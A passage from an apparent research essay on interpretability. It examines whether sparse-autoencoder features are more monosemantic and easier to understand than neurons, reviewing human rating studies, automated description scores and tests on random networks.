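The paper argues that some of these criteria provide inconclusive evidence that a unit is monosemantic, others describe properties that make a unit easier for people to understand, and only two define monosemanticity. To meet those two, a unit must correspond to a single causally relevant variable in the model's computation, and splitting it further must not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail.

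Two invented examples show that a unit can meet some of the criteria and fail others. One unit fires only on plural nouns, but later layers don't use it. It meets the first three criteria but fails the fourth, which requires a causal role. The other fires on citations, HTTP requests and price lists, and in each case makes the model predict a number next. Someone looking at the texts would call it polysemantic, even though it has a single function. People who judged the units from examples would probably prefer the first, but a circuit explanation would need the second.

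Looking at more examples wouldn't correct the mistake. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that observing a model can establish associations but not causes, so a causal claim needs an intervention or further assumptions. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues had already asked for both a description of when each feature is active and a description of its downstream effects, and for the two to be consistent. They also wanted the features together to explain a significant part of what the layer does, which judging a single feature can't establish.

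A short description can also hide a mixture of meanings. A feature that fires on the word "bank" can be labeled simply "the word *bank*", but if later layers treat riverbanks and financial banks differently, the feature combines two variables that matter. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders Through the Representation of Polysemous Words* notes that the usual metrics for an SAE, its reconstruction error and how many features it activates at a time, don't measure whether a feature can separate the senses of a word.

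The phrase "at the chosen level of detail" matters because nearly every concept can be divided. A unit for dogs may be fine enough to explain how a classifier tells dogs from cars but too coarse to explain how it tells greyhounds from whippets. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) tests monosemanticity by judging explanations of a unit at a stated granularity. On this view, whether a unit is monosemantic can depend on the task. The paper also calls for each concept to have only one unit, and it finds hidden polysemanticity in SAE features as well as several features for the same concept.

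### The cost of splitting

Researchers can make an SAE dictionary as large as they like. For the same layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 features. As a dictionary grows, a feature tends to split into several narrower ones. Some splitting is useful, because a small dictionary may have to combine distinct things in one feature. But splitting can continue past the point where it reflects anything in the network.

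The L1 penalty helps explain why a dictionary's features can differ from the directions a network uses. Suppose a network represents coloured shapes with six directions at right angles, three for colours and three for shapes. A red circle is one unit of "red" plus one unit of "circle", so the penalty is 1 + 1 = 2. A dictionary with room for nine features could instead give each combination its own direction. "Red circle" would lie halfway between "red" and "circle". By Pythagoras, the activation vector has length √2, so the penalty falls to about 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly, so the lower penalty makes training favour the nine features over the six directions that the network uses.

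Each of the nine features would look monosemantic. A person shown the examples for one of them would see only red circles. Yet a circuit built from these features would not show that the network handles colour and shape separately, so a reader would have no reason to expect the network to handle a new combination. In this case, splitting makes the explanation less faithful even though its units are more convincing. In the extreme case, a dictionary could have one feature for each activation vector in its training data, and it would then list examples without explaining anything.

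Even when the splits are real, they give the reader more to get through. If labels are correct independently of one another, a chain of 30 features whose labels are each 95% likely to be correct is entirely right about 21% of the time, which is no better than three neurons at 60% each. This comparison is somewhat unfair to long explanations, because one bad label among thirty may do little damage, while one among three probably ruins the explanation. Still, the added length can cancel the benefit of clearer units, and how much longer feature circuits are in practice has to be measured.

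### Are there discrete features to find?

It is also unclear whether networks are made of such units. There is plenty of evidence that networks represent *some* properties of their input as directions. The strong feature hypothesis makes the much stronger claim that everything a network represents consists of directions, each with a meaning that people can understand on its own. If that were true, a large enough catalogue of features would describe the whole computation.

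Olah and colleagues proposed in 2020 that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, but called the claim speculative. They compared their three claims to the three Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, two of which survive in modern biology and one of which was badly wrong. Similar features turn up in different models, which suggested to Bricken and colleagues that features have some existence beyond any one model.

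Recent evidence is mixed. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) found that more stable units tended to be more monosemantic, with a rank correlation of 0.71 across 40 combinations of dataset, model and SAE, as one would expect if the best units correspond to something real. But it also found that combinations of units matched meanings better than the best single unit did, which suggests that a concept is often represented by several units together.

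A network could also use variables that have no meaning outside its own computation. Many computer programs, for example, keep a counter of how many times they have repeated a step. The counter has a single, well-defined role, but someone who saw only the program's inputs and the counter's values would struggle to say what it stood for. A similar variable in a language model could satisfy both of the ICML paper's defining conditions and still look like noise to a person reading examples, so researchers who discard features they can't interpret would discard it.

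Some of a network's knowledge may not be stored in any unit. A chess program can choose a move because a search through thousands of positions favours it, without needing a component that represents the reason. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called such knowledge tacit, as opposed to explicit. Circuits of monosemantic features can describe only explicit knowledge. They may be just as convincing when much of the knowledge is tacit, because readers see clear labels on the features and have no similar way to judge what is missing.

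We may often understand a circuit before its units, whereas the strong hypothesis implies the reverse order. Finding an "Arabic script" feature doesn't explain how the network recognises Arabic, and the label would mean one thing if the feature only matched letters and another if it were sensitive to grammar. To find out which it does, someone has to look at what feeds into it. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that their curve detectors really detect curves. Three came from the surrounding circuit: how earlier neurons build the detector, how later neurons use it, and whether a version with weights set by hand behaves the same way.

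## What people say when they rate neurons and features

Human ratings are the main evidence that people find features easier to understand than neurons. In a typical study, raters see some texts that activate a single unit and judge how well they can interpret that unit. Their ratings depend heavily on which of the unit's activations they see.

### Judging a neuron by its strongest activations

The rule that a single category should explain 80% of a neuron's strongest activations comes from a study that compared neurons only with other neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, wanted to know whether a different nonlinear function would give a transformer more interpretable neurons. Their function, SoLU, is

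SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive fractions that add up to one, with the largest numbers getting most of the total. Multiplying each number by its fraction therefore preserves an isolated large value and shrinks values spread over several neurons. The list (4, 0, 0, 0) stays roughly the same, but (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). A property with its own neuron survives this step better than one spread over four, which pushes training toward giving properties their own neurons.

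Three of the authors rated the neurons. For each neuron, they saw about 20 passages in which it was strongly active, with the active tokens shaded, and had one to two minutes to find a rule. The 660 neurons came from ordinary and SoLU models of various sizes. They appeared in random order, and the raters didn't know which model a neuron came from. In models with up to 40 layers, the raters found a rule for about 35% of the ordinary neurons and about 60% of the SoLU neurons. In the largest models, with 64 layers, the figures were 33% and 42%. With only 60 neurons from each model, that last difference could easily be due to chance.

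Two of the raters judged about 40% of the ordinary neurons interpretable and the third only about 20%, though all three judged about 60% of the SoLU neurons interpretable. When they discussed this afterwards, the third rater seemed to have been less willing to ignore weak activations. The share of ordinary neurons counted as interpretable can therefore halve when one careful rater replaces another.

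Elhage and colleagues say that they measured only whether a brief look at a neuron suggests a plausible interpretation. A rater could miss a correct rule for lack of time, or accept a wrong one because the passages showed where the neuron fired but rarely where it should have fired and didn't. A neuron that fired on only half of all phrases about music could pass as a music neuron, since the rater wouldn't usually see the other half.

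The researchers later became more pessimistic about the method, because a neuron can have one meaning when it is strongly active and several when it is weakly active. SoLU may encourage this. On its own it made the models perform worse, so they added a normalisation step after it to rescale the activations. They suspect that this step lets the network pass on properties spread over many neurons, in activations too small for a rater to notice. If so, the new architecture improved the ratings partly by moving the ambiguity into these small activations.

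### Comparing features with neurons

Bricken and colleagues tried to avoid this weakness when they compared features with neurons in their one-layer model. They divided the range between zero and each unit's highest activation into 11 equal intervals and sampled texts from every interval. Adam Jermyn, a co-author, then scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which.

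Jermyn had also helped to write the scoring rubric. For each unit, he formed an interpretation from the tokens that activated it and the tokens it made more likely to come next. He then gave points for

- confidence in the interpretation (0–3);
- how well the activating tokens fitted it (0–5);
- how well the promoted tokens fitted it (0–3), with a possible extra point if the ones that didn't fit had clearly different effect sizes;
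- how specific it was (0–3).

The maximum total is 14, because a unit whose promoted tokens all fit can't get the extra point. The median feature interval scored 12 and the median neuron scored 0. The researchers considered features scoring above 8 quite interpretable. They call this threshold very subjective, but any reasonable threshold would fall between the two medians.

A score of 0 meant that Jermyn couldn't form any hypothesis about the neuron, which is worse than polysemanticity as people usually describe it. Someone could at least write four labels for the neuron that responds to citations and Korean, and a reader could use the prompt to choose among them. Jermyn had no label for at least half of the neurons in this sample. With more time, he might have listed several meanings for some of them, but the rubric asks for a single interpretation, so the scores don't distinguish a neuron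 with four clear meanings from one with none.

The researchers left about 11% of the dictionary's 4,096 features out of the comparison. Of these, 168 never activated on 100 million examples, and the other 292 activated on fewer than one in a million and behaved oddly in other ways. Leaving them out probably didn't matter much, because even if all of them had scored 0, the median would have fallen only to the score now at roughly the 44th percentile.

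Jermyn also found that weaker activations fitted the interpretations less well, as with the Arabic-script feature. Bricken and colleagues suggest that a feature's direction may be at a slight angle to the ideal one. Such a feature would still respond strongly to the right property, but also weakly to properties whose directions it overlapped.

How much these weak activations count depends on the sampling. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum post about a later study by the company, argues against sampling from equal intervals of activation strength and in favor of deciles, which each contain a tenth of the activations. Suppose 60% of a feature's activations fall in the weakest of 11 intervals and half of those fit its label, while every stronger activation fits. The label is then right about 95% of the time when averaged over intervals, but 70% of the time when averaged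 over activations.

Equal intervals can still be useful, though. A weak activation adds only a little of the feature's direction to the activation vector, so it usually changes the model's output less than a strong one. A researcher studying what the feature contributes to a behaviour might therefore reasonably give more weight to strong activations. Someone who uses the feature as a detector needs the 70% figure, because they want to know what it means when the feature is on.

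### Ratings of units that matter to a task

The units in a circuit may be easier or harder to understand than a random sample, so Marks and colleagues collected ratings for both. They used random units from Pythia-70M and the 30 features and 30 neurons with the largest estimated indirect effects on each of two tasks. One task was subject-verb agreement across a relative clause, and the other was using a classifier to determine someone's profession from a short biography.

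For each unit, raters saw the tokens that activated it most strongly, the tokens whose probabilities changed most when the researchers ablated it, and example texts shaded by activation. They wrote a description, then rated the unit's interpretability and its "semantic complexity" from 0 to 100. The mean interpretability ratings were:

| Units | Neurons | Features | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
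| Random | 32.6 | 52.8 | 20.2 |
| Most important for agreement | 30.2 | 62.3 | 32.1 |
| Most important for biographies | 36.0 | 81.5 | 45.5 |

Raters scored features that mattered to a task much higher than random features, but they scored important neurons almost the same as random ones. The rating gap between features and neurons in circuits for these tasks would therefore be larger than the gap of about 20 points between random features and random neurons.

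The high ratings for biography features may be due as much to the task as to the features. Many of these features detect words such as "he" or women's names, and one responds to nursing terms such as "nurse" and "RN". Almost anyone could describe them. Features for agreement have to track grammatical number or the boundaries of clauses, which most people have less practice noticing. This difference in familiarity could by itself explain the 19-point difference between the two groups of features.

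Marks and colleagues noticed that raters often labelled a feature by topic, such as "text about politics", and overlooked a grammatical pattern, such as plural nouns. This mistake could lower a rating if the topic seemed to fit badly, but it could also produce a high rating for a wrong label, and the rating alone wouldn't reveal the error. The mistake matters most for the agreement features, because a reader who believes that a plural-noun detector responds to politics will misunderstand the circuit.

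Neurons with larger effects on a task weren't easier to interpret, possibly because a neuron can affect a task through one of its meanings while the others remain just as confusing. One neuron with a large effect on the biography task seemed to fire at the beginnings and ends of sentences, but it fired more strongly on any token in a sentence containing capital letters or numbers. Marks and colleagues couldn't tell whether it contributed more to gender or to profession. Another neuron responded positively to tokens beginning with a capital letter and negatively to many others that had nothing obvious in common.

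Such neurons might still be understandable in context. The researchers describe the units' activations on general text, but a reader of a circuit explanation would know that the text was a biography. If the raters had seen only biographies, some neurons might have looked much simpler. Repeating the study with only biographies would take few resources and would test the objection that the prompt often makes clear which of a neuron's meanings applies.

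Marks and colleagues' broad definition of "neuron" probably also lowered the neuron ratings, because it includes coordinates that don't come directly after a nonlinear function. But this can't explain the whole gap, because the neurons Jermyn rated all came directly after a ReLU and still scored far below the features.

### Raters and blinding

The ratings by Jermyn and by Elhage and colleagues came from people with a stake in the result, so blinding mattered. Blinding works better for comparing SoLU neurons with ordinary neurons than for comparing features with neurons. SoLU neurons and ordinary neurons look much the same on the page, so a rater would have had trouble telling them apart. Features are sparse and their activations are never negative, while some neurons respond to much of the text, with both positive and negative activations. A rater who had worked with both features and neurons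 could probably often tell which was which without a label.

Marks and colleagues recruited their raters, whom they call crowdworkers, from the Slack channel of ARENA, whose members are machine-learning researchers interested in AI alignment and safety. Their appendix on the ratings doesn't give the number of raters or indicate that the study was blinded. Some raters may have known about SAEs and expected features to be easier to interpret than neurons. Marks and colleagues say that the choice of raters certainly influenced the results and that a random sample of people would probably have disagreed more.

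Whether this choice of raters is a flaw depends on whose opinion matters. Most people who read circuit explanations are researchers much like these raters, so the ratings are better evidence of how a technical audience responds than ratings from a random sample would be. They are little evidence of how an auditor or a doctor would respond, since either might find even a clean feature hard to interpret.

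Experts do seem to agree about features. For *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers with SAE experience separately judged whether interpretations of 40 features were plausible enough to pass, and they agreed on 37 (Cohen's kappa = 0.83). The disagreement in the SoLU study concerned ordinary neurons, so a rater's personal standard may matter more when a unit is messy. If so, the size of the gap between features and neurons depends partly on how strict the raters are, though they may all agree on its direction.

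### Testing whether people understand a unit

People can be confident in a wrong opinion about a unit, so a stricter test is to have them predict when it will be active, because predictions can be checked. Researchers who study image models have used such tests for several years. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that Borowski and colleagues introduced. Participants see the images that activate a neuron most and those that activate it least, then decide which of two new images also activates it strongly. Random guessing would be right half the time.

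Zimmermann and colleagues later applied this test to nine models, with 80 units from each. Participants were right 83% of the time for the network ResNet-50 and 80% for the vision transformer ViT-B/32. These results suggest that neurons in image models are fairly comprehensible, unlike the text neurons that Jermyn rated. However, the test uses the extremes of a neuron's activations, where even a polysemantic neuron may be easy to recognise.

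Colin and colleagues also replaced the most activating images with ones from the middle of the neuron's range, which should have left participants with almost no basis for choosing. Participants were still right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, both significantly above chance. They could use the least activating images to work out what the neuron didn't respond to, then choose the other picture. High scores therefore partly reflect elimination, to a degree that depends on the model.

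They conclude that ViT-B/32 is actually more interpretable than ResNet-50, because it scores 27 points above its baseline and ResNet-50 scores only 23 points above its own. But ResNet-50 had less room for improvement, since its baseline was higher. Each model's gain is about 57% of the distance from its baseline to a perfect score. The control experiment therefore casts doubt on the original ranking but doesn't clearly reverse it.

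Colin and colleagues designed two tasks without answer options, so that participants could not answer by elimination. They tested features that were among the most important for the model's predictions on a fixed set of images. For each feature, participants saw nine images that strongly activated it, heat maps showing where it was active, and a synthetic image optimised to activate it. In one task they clicked where they thought the feature would be active in a new image. In the other they described the feature in words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis covers about 13,400 answers from 377 people recruited online.

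On the clicking task, where 50 is chance, the typical score ranged from 71 for a model called DINOv2 to 86 for a model trained on labelled images. People evidently understood something about these features. Their confidence was a poor guide to how much, though. Average confidence was highest for DINOv2, which ranked last on the clicking task and last for agreement between different people's descriptions. It also ranked second to last for how well the descriptions fitted the images. (Colin and colleagues call this fit "plausibility", but an image-text model measured it and nobody judged how convincing the descriptions were.)

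This is a reason for caution about rating studies, because a high rating can mean only that a unit *feels* understandable. Still, average confidence differed by only 0.3 points between the six models, so people felt almost equally sure about models that ranked differently on confidence. The gap between neurons and features in the text studies is much larger, and overconfidence alone seems unlikely to explain a median of 0 for neurons and 12 for features. It could more easily explain some of the differences between groups of features.

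Researchers have also run prediction tests on language-model features. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) looked at five short texts at a time and tried to find the intruder, the one text that didn't activate a given feature. The other four activated it with similar strength. Paulo and Belrose saw the texts with highlighted tokens, but no written description of the feature. Across 56 features from SmolLM2, a small language model, they were right 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. For the strongest activations, this rose to 78%.

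Accuracy varied widely between features. It was above 80% for a third of them but below 30% for one in seven. The four activating texts came from a randomly chosen decile of the feature's activations, so the overall score counts weak activations as much as strong ones. The raters were again the authors, although they didn't know which decile they were looking at. The intruder texts had randomly highlighted tokens, which may sometimes have looked out of place even to someone who didn't understand the feature.

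A good description can help specialists even more. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts read descriptions of 30 features from a medical search model and predicted whether each would be active on a given passage. Their averaged answers were right for 27 of the 30 passages, and in the other three they expected an active feature to be inactive. This is close to a best case, because the researchers drew the features from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores.

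These language-model tests don't include neurons. *C²R* (2026), which also had people predict activations, compared two kinds of SAE. Researchers now often assume that features are the better unit and test which features are best. The earlier image studies tested neurons but didn't compare them with features. The direct human comparisons between features and neurons described here therefore still come from two small language models, one with a single layer and one with 70 million parameters.

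### From readable units to convincing explanations

None of the raters had to judge whether a unit explained a behaviour. The closest task was in *From Input to Output*, where the two experts rated the plausibility of interpretations that cover both what activates a feature and how it affects the output. An expert could accept such an interpretation and still doubt that the feature has much to do with, say, the model's choice of verb. Rating one feature can't address that doubt, because it is about the circuit.

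The ratings are most relevant to plausibility when raters can't interpret a neuron at all. If a circuit includes a neuron that scores 0, the explanation has no description of it. Readers may accept that the neuron matters because ablating it changes the output, but they aren't told why. Such an explanation seems unlikely to be as convincing as one with a sensible label in the same place.

The inference is weaker for neurons that people can partly interpret, because the prompt may rule out the meanings that lowered the neurons' ratings. The much higher ratings for task-relevant features may therefore exaggerate the advantage of a feature circuit.

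Feature circuits also contain SAE errors, which the raters in Marks and colleagues' study didn't see. Their average rating of 81.5 for 30 biography features therefore doesn't show how readers would react if they knew that some of the effect passes through these errors.

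## Automated scores and tests on random networks

Even the larger rating studies covered several hundred units at most, while a single SAE can have tens of thousands of features. Researchers therefore use language models to write and test descriptions of units. The score measures how well a description predicts when a unit is active. It doesn't measure plausibility, because nobody judges whether the description is convincing. It measures faithfulness only in a narrow sense, since a description can be right about what activates a unit and wrong about what the unit does in a circuit.

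### From a description to a score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the method at the AI company OpenAI and applied it to neurons. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used it to compare features with other units. Their version has four steps:

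1. They ran the model on 64-token fragments from 50,000 lines of web text and recorded the unit's activation on each token, rescaled to a whole number from 0 to 10.
2. They took the 20 fragments with the highest activations, gave five of them to GPT-4 along with the activations, and instructed it to suggest when the unit fires.
3. They gave this description to GPT-3.5, which predicted the activation on every token of ten other fragments, five with high activations and five chosen at random.
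4. They calculated the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. This is the unit's score. It is 1 if the predictions follow the activations perfectly and about 0 if the two are unrelated.

Scores vary a lot, even among features. Among the descriptions of the first five features in one of Cunningham and colleagues' dictionaries, one about the letter W and words beginning with it scored 0.55, and one about legal terms and court cases scored 0.19. Another, "actions performed by a subject or object", scored −0.11, slightly worse than no description.

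*Language models can explain neurons in language models*, OpenAI's summary of the work, covers all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. The vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly, and only a little over 1,000 neurons, or roughly one in 300, had a description that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI says that neurons may be highly polysemantic, but also that a neuron could represent a single concept that people have no word for. GPT-4 also wrote worse descriptions than people did. A low score can therefore mean that the neuron has several meanings, that its one meaning is hard to put into words, or that GPT-4 failed to identify it.

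### One description for a neuron with two meanings

Suppose a neuron fires at full strength on citations and on Korean, and never otherwise. The test text has 100 tokens, of which 10 are in citations and 10 are Korean. GPT-4 happens to see only citations and describes the neuron as "academic citations", so GPT-3.5 predicts full activation on the 10 citation tokens and none elsewhere. For activations that are all or nothing, the correlation is

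r = (b − a × p) ÷ √(a(1 − a) × p(1 − p))

Here a is the share of tokens that activate the neuron (0.2), p is the share on which GPT-3.5 predicts activation (0.1), and b is the share where both happen (0.1). The score is 0.08 ÷ 0.12, or about 0.67. If the neuron had four meanings with five tokens each and the description covered one of them, the score would be about 0.46. In both cases, every prediction of activity is correct, and the description loses points only for the meanings it leaves out. Changing the first description to "academic citations or Korean text" would raise its score to 1.

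The same method can overrate a polysemantic neuron. If the neuron fires at 10 on citations and at 3 on Korean, the description "academic citations" scores 0.96, because the large activations dominate the correlation. If the ten test fragments contain no Korean, the description scores 1. This is a real possibility when half of the fragments come from the neuron's strongest activations, which may all be on citations.

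Cunningham and colleagues repeated their scoring with random fragments only. All the scores fell considerably, but features still scored higher, especially in the early layers. They consider random text the better test in principle, but ten fragments contain only 640 tokens, so most units would rarely fire strongly in them. Bricken and colleagues sampled texts from across each unit's range of activations, as they had for the human ratings, and correlated the activations' ranks instead of their sizes. In the example with weak Korean activations, using ranks lowers the score from 0.96 to about 0.75, so this method is much better at revealing a weak second meaning.

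Predicting an activation for every token is expensive. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced two cheaper tests, detection and fuzzing. In detection, a language model reads a unit's description and some passages, then identifies the passages that contain activating tokens. In fuzzing, each passage has some tokens marked, and the language model identifies the passages in which the marked tokens activate the unit. The research group EleutherAI estimates that its pipeline could interpret 1.5 million GPT-2 features for $1,300 using an open model, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

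Researchers usually report both tests as an AUROC, which is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For the neuron that fires equally on citations and Korean, a model given the description "academic citations" ranks the citation passages correctly but the Korean ones only at chance, so the detection score is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The correlation of 0.67 is lower but further above its chance level of 0, so scores from different tests aren't comparable.

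### Features compared with neurons

Cunningham and colleagues compared features with several alternatives, using 150 units of each kind. They mainly studied the residual stream, the running vector that each block of a transformer reads from and adds to. The alternatives included the vector's individual coordinates, random directions, and directions found by two older statistical methods, principal component analysis and independent component analysis (ICA). Features scored far higher than the alternatives in the early layers, but only about as well as the ICA directions by layer 4, and hardly better than any of the alternatives in the final layer. SAEs may work less well in later layers, but the scoring may also underrate late features, because late units are often easiest to describe by their effect on the output and GPT-4 received only what activated them.

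Coordinates of the residual stream don't follow a nonlinear function, and Cunningham and colleagues found them no easier to interpret than random directions. Higher scores for features than for these coordinates are therefore only weak evidence about neurons in the narrower sense. In the MLP blocks, where the neurons do follow a nonlinear function, they found that many features scored higher than the neurons, but many others never activated. In a dictionary with twice as many features as neurons, fewer than half of the features might be active enough to score.

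Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model allows a fairer comparison, because its SAE was trained on neurons that come directly after a ReLU. Anthropic's model Claude wrote a description of each unit and predicted its activation on 540 tokens. The predictions were significantly better for features than for neurons, which agrees with the human ratings.

These tests cover only what activates a unit. OpenAI's summary gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. It could be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter, or counting sentences. The description "fires on full stops" would score equally well in both cases, but a circuit explanation must specify which role the neuron plays.

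Bricken and colleagues therefore also tested whether the descriptions predicted the units' effects. They gave Claude a description based on the texts that activated a unit and asked whether the unit made a given token more likely to come next. Half of the tokens were among those the unit promoted most, and half were random, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons. A person could get the same scores by knowing the answer for 48% of the tokens for features and 16% for neurons, and guessing the rest. By that measure, the descriptions were three times as informative for features as for neurons.

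This is stronger evidence than the activation scores, because Claude wrote the descriptions without seeing the promoted tokens. If what activates a unit also predicts what it does, one description can describe both its input and output connections in a circuit. However, a one-layer model is an easy case because its MLP block feeds directly into the output, whereas a unit in the middle of a large model mainly affects other units.

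### How much of the gap comes from using one description?

Some early neuron scores were probably low because the descriptions were poor. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) generated several descriptions of a neuron from different groups of the examples that activated it most strongly, and kept the descriptions that scored best. They trained an eight-billion-parameter explainer model on these, then published descriptions of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On automated metrics, the descriptions were about as good as a human expert's.

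The neurons can still be hard to describe even if GPT-4 matches an expert. An expert writing a single description of the neuron that responds to citations and Korean would face the same problem as GPT-4. Choosing the best of several descriptions helps only if one of them covers most of what the neuron does.

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that allows several descriptions per unit. PRISM collects 1,000 text excerpts from the top 1% of a unit's activations, converts each into a vector that represents its meaning, and sorts the vectors into five clusters. A language model then describes each cluster from its 20 most activating excerpts. The five descriptions should be similar if the unit has one meaning and different if it is polysemantic. One GPT-2 XL neuron that OpenAI had listed as possibly monosemantic responded to several distinct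 concepts.

To score a description, a language model writes ten texts that fit it. The score is the share of comparisons in which one of these texts activates the unit more than a control text does, with 1,000 control texts available. The averages were:

| Units | One description, earlier method | Average of PRISM's five | Best of PRISM's five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
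| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| GPT-2 Small features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma Scope features | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

(Gemma Scope is a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models. The earlier method for GPT-2 XL is that of Bills and colleagues.)

On average, PRISM's descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons are no better than the single descriptions from Bills and colleagues' method. The improvement comes from choosing the best of five descriptions, which raises the score even if the descriptions are worthless. With ten test texts and 1,000 controls, the score for an unrelated description has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.09, so the best of five independent, unrelated descriptions would score about 0.61 on average. The neurons' best scores of 0.85 and 0.71 are still well above that. For GPT-2 XL, a single description scores 28% of the way from 0.5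 to a perfect score, and the best of five scores about 62% of the way from 0.61 to a perfect score.

Limiting each neuron to one description therefore seems to account for a good part of the neurons' low scores. But the best of five still describes only one of the neuron's meanings. A neuron gets a high score even if the other four descriptions are wrong, so the result doesn't show that the five descriptions together explain the neuron. A better test would join them with "or" and score the joint description by how well it predicts the neuron's activations. In the example with citations and Korean, the joint description would score 1. For the neurons that left Adam Jermyn without any hypothesis, joining descriptions might not help.

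Surprisingly, features score lower than neurons in the bottom two rows of the table. Kopf and colleagues conclude that neurons yield more reliable interpretations than SAE features. I think there are two reasons to doubt this.

The neurons and the features come from different models, so their scores aren't directly comparable. The scoring formula may also penalise sparse units, because it counts a comparison as a success only if the fitting text has the strictly higher activation, and a feature that is inactive on both texts therefore fails. If a feature never fires on control texts but fires on five of the ten fitting ones, the formula gives it 0.5, while counting ties as half would give 0.75. Such ties could explain why the average for Gemma Scope fell below 0.5, which wouldn't normally happen even with unrelated descriptions.

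Kopf and colleagues' other measure reverses the order. It takes the difference in mean activation between fitting and control texts and divides it by the standard deviation for the control texts. With PRISM's best description, the two sets of features average 6.0 and 5.3, and the two sets of neurons average 3.0 and 1.2. These averages are also unreliable, because scores vary enormously between units and a feature that rarely fires on control texts has a small standard deviation, which can inflate its score. The study is good evidence that many neurons need more than one description, but it doesn't settle whether neurons or features are easier to describe.

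### Features of networks that have learned nothing

SAE features could have clear descriptions because of patterns in the text rather than what the network has learned. Text contains many distinct words and topics, and a method for finding sparse patterns might detect them in any network that processes text. Researchers can test this by training an SAE on the activations of a network with random weights.

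Bricken and colleagues made such a network by shuffling the numbers within each weight matrix of their one-layer model. This preserves the distribution of the weights but destroys what the model learned. Many of the resulting features fired on a single token, such as "file" or "nature". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of a recognisable kind of text, such as computer code. The researchers couldn't find interpretations of these that made much sense. They concluded that training gives a model's activations a richer structure than the tokens alone would.

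Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a larger version of this test. They used Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters and trained SAEs on five versions of each:

- the ordinary trained model;
- the model as it was before any training;
- a model with all its weights replaced by random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals;
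- a model randomised in the same way, except for the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input) and the matching weights at the output;
- a control, in which the trained model received a new random vector every time a token occurred, so that no token had a consistent representation.

A Llama model with 70 billion parameters described 100 features from each SAE and tested the descriptions by fuzzing. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. Detection gave similar results. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored noticeably lower, which may help explain why this study's findings differ from those of Bricken and colleagues.

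Dictionary size could be part of the reason. Heap and colleagues used 64 features per coordinate, so the largest model's dictionary has over 250,000 features and the smallest model's has only about 33,000. Pythia has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so only the larger dictionary has room for a feature for every token.

One feature from a model with random weights fires on the word "tasks". Its automatic description refers to tasks, responsibilities or jobs, "often in a professional or organizational context", although one of the feature's three strongest examples concerns the tasks of mitochondria. The description sounds like a concept that a language model might learn, and it would look natural in a circuit diagram. Another feature fires on "Stark", as in Tony Stark and Starkville, and its description refers to people or entities with authority.

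A random network can have such features because it still treats the same token in the same way each time. Suppose the input is a sum of a few directions, x = Σ f_i v_i. Multiplying it by any weight matrix W gives

Wx = Σ f_i (W v_i)

A random multiplication changes the directions, but the same few are still active with the same strengths, so an SAE can still find them. The nonlinear functions make the real case more complicated. Heap and colleagues found in toy experiments that random networks seemed to preserve this sparse structure or even increase it, but they leave open which effect explains the results for transformers.

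The scores may be accurate, since a description that mentions tasks does help to predict when the "tasks" feature fires. Heap and colleagues point out that the SAE may correctly capture the little that a random network computes. They conclude that a high average score can't show that the features reflect something the model has learned, though they don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

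A second measurement did separate the trained models from the randomised ones. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens in its strongest examples. Entropy is 0 bits for a feature that fires on one token and 3 bits for a feature that fires equally on eight. In the trained models, it rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later features are more abstract. In the randomised models, it was generally lower and didn't rise in the same way, and features that fired on a wider range of tokens tended to have lower scores. Only the trained model had features that fired on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions well.

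Heap and colleagues also mention a study of models trained on chess games, in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones. They suggest that language is unusual because a useful concept often corresponds to a rare word. A knight fork is an important concept in chess, but no single move in the notation represents it, so a random network has no existing input feature to pass on.

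These controls make the gap between feature and neuron scores harder to interpret. Heap and colleagues didn't score the neurons of their random networks, but those neurons would presumably respond to arbitrary mixtures of tokens, while many of the features respond to one token each. Features would then score higher than neurons even in a network that had learned nothing. Such a gap would be real, and a reader might well find the features clearer, but it would be weak evidence that the features are the units in which a trained model computes.

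The promoted-token test is less open to this objection. Bricken and colleagues trained their SAE only on activations, without any information about how the rest of the model used them. They argue that any sensible effects the features have on the output must therefore come from the model. This makes the 74% accuracy better evidence of learned structure than a high activation score.

### How much scores depend on the method

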